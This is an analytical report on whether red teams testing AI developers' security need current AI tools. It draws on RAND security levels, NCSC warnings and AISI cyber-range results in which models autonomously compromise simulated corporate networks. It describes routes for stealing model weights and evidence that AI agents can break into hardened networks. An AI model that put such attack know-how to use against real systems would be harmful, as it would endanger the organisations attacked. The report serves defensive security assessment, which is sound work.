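# Equipping red teams with current AI tools so that security tests of AI developers reflect real attackers

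## What do security tests of AI developers measure, and which attackers do they stand in for?

In computer security, a red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack it, to find out whether a real attacker would succeed. Companies that develop advanced AI models employ or hire red teams to test the computers, buildings and staff that guard their secrets. (These companies also use "red-teaming" to mean trying to get a model to give harmful answers, which is a different activity.) The test results inform judgements about security, for example that a company's most valuable files are safe from criminals but perhaps not from a foreign intelligence service. Attackers now use AI models in their work, so a red team with weaker AI, or none, may not resemble the attackers it represents.

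### What an AI developer has to protect

The most prized asset is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, focuses on weights alone because most of the cost of developing a model goes into this one set of files. Training GPT-4 cost OpenAI a reported $78 million, and training Gemini Ultra cost Google nearly $200 million. By contrast, running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

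Theft also removes the developer's controls. A thief can run the model on machines the developer cannot monitor and retrain it until it no longer refuses harmful requests, as Sella Nevo, who led the study, explained in the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The defender's one natural advantage is that a leading model's weights run to terabytes, and that much data is hard to move unnoticed.

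Research insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper, lack this bulk, and some fit into a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same organisation, reports that better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Insights sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. The study lists 44 ways to steal them, and the experts it drew on worried most about those that involve people, including employees accidentally revealing something at a conference. A test of the company's network measures little of its exposure to these methods. A developer might also reasonably protect its weights far better than its insights, so a claim that a company has reached some level of security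 is incomplete unless it names the asset.

Attackers may also target internal systems, such as code repositories, login services, staff laptops, and AI tools that can read much of the company's code. These systems matter in themselves and as a route to the model weights, since an intruder will seldom get directly onto the server that holds them. Security staff at leading AI companies told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues of a growing concern that a coding assistant with broad access might show restricted material to employees who aren't cleared to see it. Both studies concentrate on theft, and a test designed around theft may miss sabotage of a model.

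### Scans, penetration tests, red teams and emulation

A company that announces outsiders have tested its security may mean any of several kinds of test. The cheapest is a vulnerability scan, in which a program identifies the software on each machine in a network and checks it against a database of known weaknesses. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes scanning as fast but shallow. Scans raise many false alarms, and because they rate each flaw in isolation, they may rate several minor flaws as low-risk even when those flaws together open a path to something valuable. Someone with expertise has to interpret the resulting list.

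A penetration test is an authorised attempt to find and exploit weaknesses in a defined set of systems within a fixed time. The testers learn which flaws can be combined because they exploit the ones they find. The IT staff usually know about the test and can help keep it from breaking anything. The client receives a list of weaknesses that the testers have shown to be real, with advice on fixing them.

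A red-team exercise starts from an attacker's goal, which for an AI developer might be a copy of the model weights. Senior managers approve the exercise, but the defenders usually get no warning, so it tests their alertness as well as their software. Secrecy makes the exercise more expensive, because testers have to work slowly to avoid being noticed by security staff, as Scarfone and colleagues note in describing what they call covert testing. A team that needs only one way in will normally take an easy one and not examine the rest. The client therefore learns about a route to the goal and whether anyone noticed the team, but not how many other routes exist.

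Adversary emulation is a red-team exercise that copies the known methods of a particular attacker or class of attacker, so it requires intelligence about that attacker before it begins. When an authority oversees such an exercise on live systems, it is usually called threat-led penetration testing. Emulation is the only one of these methods that requires testers to name the attacker in advance; with the others, often nobody asks whom the testers represent.

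### Classes of attacker and levels of protection

By 2024, several AI companies had published policies that specified which kinds of attacker a model should be protected from, based on how dangerous the model was. The policies gave little detail on the security measures this would require. RAND interviewed 32 experts from national-security agencies, the security industry and AI companies to provide that detail.

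The study first lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Many are mundane, such as exploiting out-of-date software or using stolen passwords. But seven involve physical intrusion, and five work through people, by bribery, extortion or placing a candidate in a job. A test of computer networks would therefore miss nearly a third of the list, and RAND stresses that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another.

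Experts then estimated each class of attacker's chance of succeeding with each vector in a single operation against an average technology company with basic defences. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent and a score of 5 means more than 80 per cent. Bribery scores 1 for the two weakest classes, 4 for the next two and 5 for the strongest. Eight vectors are likely out of reach for any attacker below the level of a state-backed operation. The scores are rounded judgements, and the experts agreed much more closely about amateurs and criminals than about states.

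The classes themselves are the operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each is a ceiling on what one operation can draw on.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Lone professionals, capable groups on low-priority targets | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
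| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; insiders have fewer resources but real access |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100, from varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state powers such as legal cover |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

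Each budget covers a single operation, and a state that already owns the tools and the access pays little to use them again. A company could not hire a full imitation of OC4 for $10 million, because it could not buy much of what makes OC4 dangerous.

The study defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which correspond to the five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5. A system at a given level can likely thwart attackers of the matching class, but the wording is weaker for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 to be currently unachievable. The study lists an estimated minimum set of security measures for each level and states that these lists are neither a standard nor a compliance regime.

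That caveat is the reason a claim to have reached a level depends on testing. The level is a statement about an outcome, namely that a certain attacker will probably fail. The list of measures is an estimate of what the outcome takes. A developer could tick every item and still fall short, because one forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server is enough. So testing is itself among the measures, and the demands rise steeply:

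- **SL1:** the company's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year.
- **SL2:** an accredited outside organisation reviews and penetration-tests the system before anyone considers it secure.
- **SL3:** the security team runs penetration tests continuously, testers try the physical defences, and an elite outside team with substantial funding attacks the system. That team gets the design, the source code, employee credentials and any further access it asks for.
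- **SL4:** the outside team also needs a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. People try to get the weights out starting from the very server that stores them, and software inside the protected area keeps trying to copy itself out to the internet.
- **SL5:** a dedicated team of top specialists searches for zero-days, which are weaknesses that the software's maker does not yet know about.

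From SL3 upwards, the developer must also maintain independent layers of defence (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5), each of which should hold if all the others fail. Testers attack each layer separately, and the whole system fails the test if any layer is breached. This standard is much stricter than that of an ordinary red-team exercise, where defenders can succeed by catching the intruder at any point.

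Scarfone and colleagues point out that testing is less likely than a review of documents and settings to expose weak policies and configurations, so a sound security claim needs both. The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder OC5. Because the checklist is so uncertain at those levels, security claims have to rely more on testing there, but convincing imitations of the attacker are also hardest to find.

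### The tester as a stand-in

RAND asks at SL3 for a team that "can effectively simulate an actor with the relevant capabilities". A developer has consultants try to steal its weights to learn whether a real attacker, such as a criminal syndicate, could steal them. The test supports a conclusion about the syndicate only as far as the consultants resemble it in skill, time, tools and starting access.

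Testers can have far less time than the attackers they stand in for. If a developer hires four good testers for three weeks, they put in twelve person-weeks. That is more than OC2, a single person working for several weeks. OC3 means ten people working for several months. If "several" is four, they put in about 170 person-weeks, roughly fourteen times as much as the testers. OC4, a hundred people working for a year, comes to 5,200 person-weeks, more than four hundred times as much. The comparison is crude, because a very skilled tester may do in a day what a mediocre criminal never could, but no plausible difference in talent would make up for the gap with OC4.

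Attackers' patience matters as well as their labour. Nevo described the SolarWinds intrusion to Rodriguez and Harris. Investigators attribute it to a Russian espionage group. The attackers compromised a software supplier, picked more than 200 valuable organisations from its customers, and had access for about 14 months before anyone caught them. Their malware did nothing for about the first two weeks. A red team that copied this behaviour in a three-week test would spend most of the test waiting.

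Testers work under other restraints that attackers ignore. They avoid anything that might bring down a live system, and may do risky work at night or on a duplicate. They must also obey the law, so a hired team cannot threaten an employee's family or break into a supplier that has not agreed to take part, although extortion and supply-chain attacks are both on RAND's list. Covert tests also tend to have a stopping point. Scarfone and colleagues describe how a team may stop once it has gained a certain level of access, or when the next step would cause serious damage. This is sensible for most clients, but at an AI developer it can leave out the most important step, which is moving terabytes out of the building's network. Several of the strongest defences act only at that step. At SL4, for example, hardware limits how much data can leave the protected area, perhaps to 5 per cent of the weights'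 size in a year. The attempts that begin at the weights' own server are meant to test this step.

Clients make up for some of these handicaps by helping the testers. The most common help is an assumed foothold, in which the team starts with some access to the internal network, as though it had already got past the outer defences, and sees how far it can go. The access may be an ordinary user's account or, depending on the test's purpose, an administrator's. An assumed foothold saves the weeks or months a patient attacker might spend getting in, and it also lets the team stand in for an insider, who already has access.

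AI companies have good reason to test for insider attacks. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of a company that gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98 per cent sure of each of them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or a little over one in three. On those numbers, an attacker with an employee's credentials is likely, so SL3 requires the outside team to have such credentials.

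Giving a red team starting access or inside information makes its findings conditional. If a team that starts with an engineer's account reaches the weights, the developer learns what an attacker could do with such an account, but not how hard it is to compromise one. Inside information can also spoil a test meant to imitate an outsider. Scarfone and colleagues therefore advise teams that test from both inside and outside to start from the outside, before they learn things about the network that an adversary would not know. Restrictions on the team make a system look safer than it is and help makes it look weaker, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. For example, an account on the internal network does not make up for a ban on bribery. Readers need to know the team's starting access, hours worked and forbidden methods before deciding which class of attacker, if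 any, it resembled.

RAND is less specific about tools than about any other way a red team should resemble real attackers. The red-teaming requirements cover a team's skill, funding, access and experience, but do not mention the AI models it should have. The attacker classes are likewise defined by numbers of people, months and dollars, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted them unchanged in 2026. Testers have long known that outdated tools make a test outdated. In 2008 Scarfone and colleagues told assessors to install the latest database updates before running any scanner, since a scanner recognises only the weaknesses already in its database. The feasibility scores record what experts thought attackers could do in 2024, with a warning that this might change substantially for some vectors.

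## Why would a test without strong AI understate the risk?

RAND's requirements for red teams leave out AI. The case for giving testers strong AI is that attackers no longer work as they did in 2024. With AI, they can work faster, keep going for longer, look in more places, or do things that used to be beyond their skill. Testers without it examine less of the same system in the time they have, so when they find nothing, their report rules out less than its readers may suppose.

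### Do attackers gain, and do testers fall behind?

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, forecast in 2025 that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known weaknesses. In November 2026 it announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers were using harnesses (software around a model that gives it tools, memory and checks on its output) originally designed for red teams. The agency found that, compared with people who lacked these harnesses, the attackers worked faster, searched exhaustively, learned at once from failures and spent little.

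Attack suits automation because an attempt to break in clearly either works or doesn't, and failure does the attacker little harm. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, made this point in a post that Martin covered in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Defenders can't tell as easily whether they have succeeded, and a mistaken change to a live system can cause the disruption they are trying to prevent.

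This evidence better supports claims that AI increases attackers' speed, persistence and breadth than claims that it gives them new skills. The weaknesses the NCSC saw attackers exploit were not new, and it thought good basic security would prevent nearly all of the attacks. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals. The evidence is also recent. As late as September, Martin noted that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but attacks had not risen to match.

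A competent test without AI can miss ordinary weaknesses that it is able to find, because it covers too little of the system. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an AI-assisted attacker can now find in minutes. A human tester could recognise the key just as easily, but has to look in the right place. *The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing* (2025) describes manual testing as laborious, with many failed attempts before one works, and credits AI with saving hours on dead ends. In *The next evolution of the penetration test must include agentic AI*, Kaplan, who runs the security-testing company Synack and has a commercial interest in the argument, cites industry research in which organisations tested only 32 per cent of what they exposed to attack. A larger human team would also raise that percentage.

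To catch up with attackers, testers need skill and effort as well as access to a model. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its own cloud systems with leading models, it found settings that needed fixing, but the methods that staff put more effort into gave more conclusive results. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in a hacking contest with 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only ones, experienced teams did considerably better with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. A test report that mentions AI therefore needs to name the model and harness and describe the people who ran them.

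### How much a clean report rules out

A clean report is less reassuring when testers find a smaller share of the routes open to attackers. In a hypothetical group of 100 AI developers, 50 have a route that an attacker could use to reach the model weights. Testers who find 40 per cent of such routes discover 20 and miss 30. They give clean reports to 80 companies, 30 of which have a route, so a company with a clean report still has a 37.5 per cent chance of having one. Testers who find 80 per cent miss only 10 and give 60 clean reports, so the chance falls to 10 in 60, or about 17 per cent.

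If *p* is the chance that a usable route exists before the test and *d* is the chance that the testers would find it, the chance that one exists after a clean report is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*). If a board thinks *d* is 80 per cent when it is 40 per cent, it will estimate the remaining risk at less than half its true value, provided *p* is below 62.5 per cent. The board can't easily discover the error, because a route that testers miss doesn't appear in their report.

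The results also depend on how many companies had a usable route to begin with. If only 10 of the 100 did, a company with a clean report would still have about a 6 per cent chance of having one after the weaker test and 2 per cent after the stronger test, a difference that might not justify much expense. If 90 did, the chances would be 84 and 64 per cent, and neither report would be very reassuring.

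Attackers' use of AI can change both numbers. Suppose it makes practical some routes that used to take too much labour, so that 70 of the 100 companies now have a usable one, and testers without AI find only 30 per cent of this larger set because the additional routes are the laborious ones. A clean report then leaves a 62 per cent chance that the company has a usable route. A clean report from the same test of the same network is now less reassuring because the attackers have improved.

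### Four things AI changes about an attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates expected yearly losses by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. AI can raise the chance of success by finding more weaknesses and turning more of them into working attacks. It can raise the number of attempts by making each one cheaper and reducing the need for skilled people.

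AI already helps find many more weaknesses in some settings. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with the five to ten it usually finds in a month. Many bugs lead to nothing valuable, so an attacker wouldn't necessarily have ten times as many ways in.

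Turning weaknesses into an attack is a separate skill from finding them, and often means combining several. Researchers told Axios that the models were getting better at linking seemingly minor flaws into a workable attack. Small improvements at each step compound because an attack usually fails if any necessary step fails, so Murray and colleagues multiply the steps' chances of success. In a hypothetical attack with five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the attacker succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. If AI increases each step's chance to 70 per cent, the attacker succeeds about 17 per cent of the time. Testers who can't combine the flaws may rate all five as low-risk and report no route to the weights.

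A low price per attempt matters because attackers can try again. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long attack run on a simulated network costs roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and modify. RAND's weakest class of attacker, OC1, has up to $1,000 for a whole operation. That budget would cover 11 runs with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or about 840 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far into the network.

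Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent over five attempts (1 − 0.98^5) and 87 per cent over a hundred. A red team that fails in five attempts has therefore told its client little about an attacker who can make a hundred. RAND similarly warns that its feasibility scores describe a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success is higher where many operations are likely.

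The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they won't be. If "2 per cent" means that 2 systems in 100 have a certain flaw, an attacker who tries the same thing a hundred times on one system still has a 2 per cent chance. Repetition helps when the attempts differ, for example because a model tries another path each time or a new employee receives each message. Defenders can also limit the number of attempts. If they notice the attacker and shut them out after 20, the chance in the example stops at 33 per cent.

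The evidence that AI lets attackers manage with fewer skilled people has changed quickly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 157 people, some of them using chatbots from 2025. The gains from AI were mostly statistically insignificant, and nearly everyone failed the harder challenges with or without it. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request. The same research group then gave the challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models carry out tasks on a computer. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 altogether, from instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge. The retest had no comparison group and no defenders,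 but it is a good reason not to assume that a red team with a 2025 chatbot can show what an attacker with a 2026 agent could do.

A red-team exercise can capture only some of the risk from attackers who use AI. Testers with strong AI can show how much better an attacker might find and exploit weaknesses, and they can make more attempts in the time available. But the developer has to estimate separately how many more people will now attack it, because the exercise can't show that.

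### Inside help, time and permission

Testers get inside help, such as the system's design and source code at SL3, which might make up for weaker tools because they have less need to search. For a small component, such as the software through which staff use the weights, a few experts might read everything relevant in three weeks, so AI would probably add little.

Inside help makes AI more useful when a test covers a whole company's code and cloud accounts, because it gives the testers far more to read. Axios reported that XBOW, which sells AI penetration testing, described Anthropic's Mythos as "extremely powerful for source code audits". Testers can have inside help and AI at the same time. A practitioner writing for SANS, a security training organisation, described a team of sixteen that had worked with clients' source code for 15 years and had added AI for the past 15 months. Credentials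 are a weaker substitute for AI than source code is, because they save the testers the work of getting in but don't widen the search afterwards.

AI eases the testers' shortage of time, since agents can work overnight and in parallel. Four testers on a three-week job already have only about a fourteenth of an OC3 criminal group's labour. If AI let the criminals do five times as much in each hour (an invented figure) and the testers had no AI, the gap would grow to about seventyfold. Giving both sides the same AI would bring it back to about fourteenfold, at least for work done at a computer. A better model doesn't give testers permission to bribe an engineer or crash a server, so an AI-equipped test would measure the risk of bribery no better than an ordinary one.

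Testers will still use AI more cautiously than attackers do. They can tell clearly when an attack has worked, which makes attacks easy to automate, but they share the defenders' worry about breaking live systems. Consultants also have to answer to the company's board, which, as Chismon remarked, can't shout at an attacker over the phone. Even a red team with the attackers' own model may therefore search less aggressively than attackers would, and so understate the risk.

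### Attackers who have better tools than anyone can buy

The most capable states may have little use for a commercial model. RAND expects OC4 attackers to hold many zero-days and methods that outsiders may not discover for years. They also have more people to do the work. RAND cites a 2023 statement by the FBI director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. On this view, even a red team with the best public AI is nothing like such an attacker, so giving it those tools hardly matters.

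If the best available AI tools still leave a red team far less capable than a state, weaker tools would leave it even less capable, so the objection isn't a good reason for testers to go without the best ones. It does mean that a clean report from an AI-equipped team can't support a claim that the developer can stop the strongest states.

A successful attack by the testers is much more informative than a failed one. Each of RAND's classes of attacker has all the capacities of the classes below it, so if testers who imitate a criminal group use a public model to reach the weights, a state could presumably do so too. Strong AI therefore makes a test better at proving that a developer falls short of a high security level, even where the test can't prove that the developer has reached one.

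### When strong AI makes a test overstate the risk

An AI-equipped test can also make a system look weaker than it is. Developers restrict some of their strongest models to selected organisations. If a red team uses one of these models to reach the weights, and criminals have nothing comparable, the red team has demonstrated an attack that criminals can't yet carry out. The developer might then delay a product or spend money on the wrong defence.

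Attackers who lack the strongest AI models today may have comparable ones within months. In mid-2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A developer that tests once a year would still be relying on the result when attackers caught up. Some attackers needn't wait for open-weight models, since the NCSC says they also buy access to models from illegal resellers.

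Open-weight models may not stay the same distance behind closed ones. AISI cautioned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. Closed models also keep improving. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, which the version AISI tested before release had not done. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by repeating a successful attack with a weaker model that the relevant attackers already have. If the attack works with both models, the fix is urgent. If it fails with the weaker one, the developer probably has some months to fix the problem.

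Ignoring detection is another way to overstate the risk. The NCSC finds that attackers' AI harnesses are noisy and easy to detect, although future ones may not be. In a penetration test that the defenders let run, an agent that gets through after many conspicuous failures counts as a success, even though defenders might have stopped it early in a real attack. A covert red-team exercise would show whether the defenders detect and stop such an agent.

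Noise can also make a test misleading in the opposite direction. If defenders catch the AI agent on the first day and the testers have no quieter method, the company learns little about a patient human intruder. *The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing* observes that human testers tend to probe more discreetly, which is a good reason to give AI to skilled testers rather than replace them with it.

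### Which attackers the argument fits

The argument is strongest for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who are individuals short of skill and labour, both of which AI supplies cheaply. Of the nine kinds of attack that Murray and colleagues modelled, phishing (deceptive messages) by OC1 attackers gained the most from the AI of late 2025. A developer with SL3 protections may still keep such people out. But if it relies on a test to confirm this, testers who work without AI will be imitating an amateur who may no longer be typical.

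The argument is also fairly strong for OC3. Professional criminals already have the skill, so AI mainly helps them attack faster and more broadly, which is where a small red team is most outnumbered. However, the modelling suggests that AI would substantially increase ransomware attacks on small companies but only modestly increase successful attacks on large ones, which AI developers more closely resemble. OC3 also includes insiders. An employee who already has access to the weights gains little from finding a way in faster, though AI might give them the technical skill to copy the weights unnoticed.

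For OC4, the argument supports giving testers AI, but not putting much trust in their reports when they find no problems. RAND says the leading states can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, and labour saved on one could go into another. The argument is weak for OC5, because Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of late 2025 gives no gain in OC5 espionage. They estimated that even a hypothetical system that could solve every task in the two benchmarks they used would hardly improve its chance of success.

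Those estimates deserve only modest weight. Human experts assessed just one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, and language models simulating experts assessed the rest. Where the two could be compared, the humans expected much larger increases in risk. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Models have also improved considerably since the estimates were made. In December 2026, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) described their progress as changing the risk calculation for all organisations. Even so, no model a red team can buy will provide the infrastructure and access that OC5 attackers have spent decades building.

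## How well does AI attack simulated networks, alone and with people?

How much a red team loses by working without AI depends on what current models can do. The most detailed evidence comes from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for attack and defence exercises. The UK's AISI gives a model a goal and a starting point in such a network, then lets it work without human help.

### The Last Ones, a weakly defended network

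Many hacking tests use capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was solving AISI's expert-level challenges 73 per cent of the time. No model had solved any of them before April 2025. But these puzzles test skills in isolation, while an intruder in a company has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small corporate network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates it would take people 20 hours.

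Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a later round of testing, reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. These rates are imprecise because there were so few attempts. Even if the true success rates were equal, chance would produce a gap as wide as 3 against 6 more than a third of the time.

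The Last Ones was an easy target in several respects. AISI had planted a route for the model to find, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. A developer with even moderately good security could reasonably have thought the result was weak evidence about its own network.

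The results also depend on how much computing power the tester uses. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the cap. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven earlier models and found that each tenfold increase in computing power added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of a plateau. A red team that limits its agent to too few tokens may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

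A red team's choice of model matters too, because models improve quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* If the length doubles every 4.7 months, a red team with a year-old model could complete tasks only about a sixth as long as a current model could. If it doubles every 8 months, the tasks would be a little over a third as long.

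### Zero Energy, a hardened network

AISI made its next ranges harder. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research, so it resembles an AI developer more closely than The Last Ones did. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed its design. Designing, building and securing it took five months.

The network has separate zones for corporate, management and research systems. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine that looks for malicious activity (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The models' only goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research zone. AISI planted no route through the network, so the models had to find their own.

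AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

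GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some coverage compared the five-hour run with the five months spent building the network. That building time doesn't show how long human attackers would need to break in.

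Twelve successes in twelve runs is much firmer evidence than three in ten. If the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78 per cent, it would get a perfect score less than one time in twenty. AISI's chief executive said in a post that the institute had expected the range to last much longer (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

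The way the models succeeded also surprised AISI. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. This behavior weakens the argument that a well-configured network is safe from AI because models can only repeat published attacks.

### What Zero Energy implies about a defended AI developer

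AISI tested the models without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, the training that makes a model refuse hacking requests and the filters that block them. The public version should refuse a request to attack a company. OpenAI also tightened the safeguards when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, and gives a version with fewer refusals only to approved security workers. The result therefore shows what the model can do, but not which attackers could get it to do so. An approved red team could probably get closer to the tested model than a typical criminal could. A developer that wants to know whether criminals could break in today should treat the result as an overestimate, unless it has reason to think they can get round the safeguards.

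The low price of these runs is a reason not to dismiss the weakest attackers for long. An OC1 attacker's $1,000 would pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. Done one after another, they would take a little over three days. But such an attacker lacks a place to start inside the network and a version of the model without its safeguards.

Zero Energy's protective software ran automatically, but no security team, human or AI, investigated its warnings or shut the intruder out. The runs therefore can't show whether the model would escape notice at a company with security staff on duty day and night. If defenders had a 10 per cent chance each hour (an invented figure) of noticing the agent and removing it, a run of 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would finish before the agent was removed about 1 per cent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would do so about 20 per cent of the time, and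 its fastest about 57 per cent. Against an active defence, the newer model's speed could matter far more than the money it saves.

Real detection wouldn't work at a steady hourly rate, and an agent that had to avoid notice might work more slowly. Sperisen and colleagues think that tests now need active defenders because models have become too capable for simpler settings. They add that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. A covert red-team exercise at the developer avoids this last problem because it tests the defenders who would face a real attack.

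A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the network's outer edge. Zero Energy is therefore poor evidence about whether AI could get into an AI developer from outside, but better evidence about what happens once an attacker has a foothold, which is where many red-team exercises begin. The models had no login details, unlike the outside team that RAND recommends at SL3, which receives employees' credentials. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside.

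The network was also easier to attack than a very well-run one. AISI had to turn off a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A developer that installed updates within days and used every available protection might have stopped some of the runs.

The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems built up over time. Having fewer systems gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search, so the network could be either easier or harder to attack. For an AI developer, the missing cloud services are probably the most important difference. Much of a developer's work may run in the cloud, where access depends on different systems from those in Zero Energy, so success against one is only weak evidence about the other.

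An intruder with administrative control of an AI developer's research systems would also still have to find the model weights and copy them out, a step that Zero Energy did not include. A developer that limits how much data can leave could lose control of many of its machines and still prevent the theft of its weights, though its research insights would be much harder to protect.

Some of the limits may make the models look weaker than they are. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Zorz reports that AISI thinks a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve them. A developer would therefore be unwise to rely on careful configuration alone to stop an intruder who is already inside its network and has a model of this strength. Its security case would have to rest more on detecting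 the intruder and restricting what can leave the network, and Zero Energy tested neither.

### Nineteen models against 300 servers

*The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 servers, whereas a range tests whether a model can go deep into one network. Each server had one vulnerable program and either one or three programs with no known weakness. The vulnerable programs contained 30 real flaws made public between 2015 and 2025. A model received the server's address and some common security tools, and had to find the vulnerable program and take control of the server. It had three attempts at each server, with a limit of about 40 minutes or 40 steps.

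The 19 models, released between June 2024 and December 2025, broke into between 10.7 and 69.3 per cent of the servers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. Raising the number of sound programs from one to three lowered the average success rate only slightly, from about 39 to 36 per cent. Models with higher scores on a general test of ability tended to break into more servers.

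The best score, 69 per cent, is the share of servers broken into in at least one of three attempts. The success rate for single attempts could be as low as 23 per cent, if only one attempt worked on each of those servers. The best-of-three score is more useful for judging an attacker who can try repeatedly, but a red team with one night on a live system might care more about the chance per attempt.

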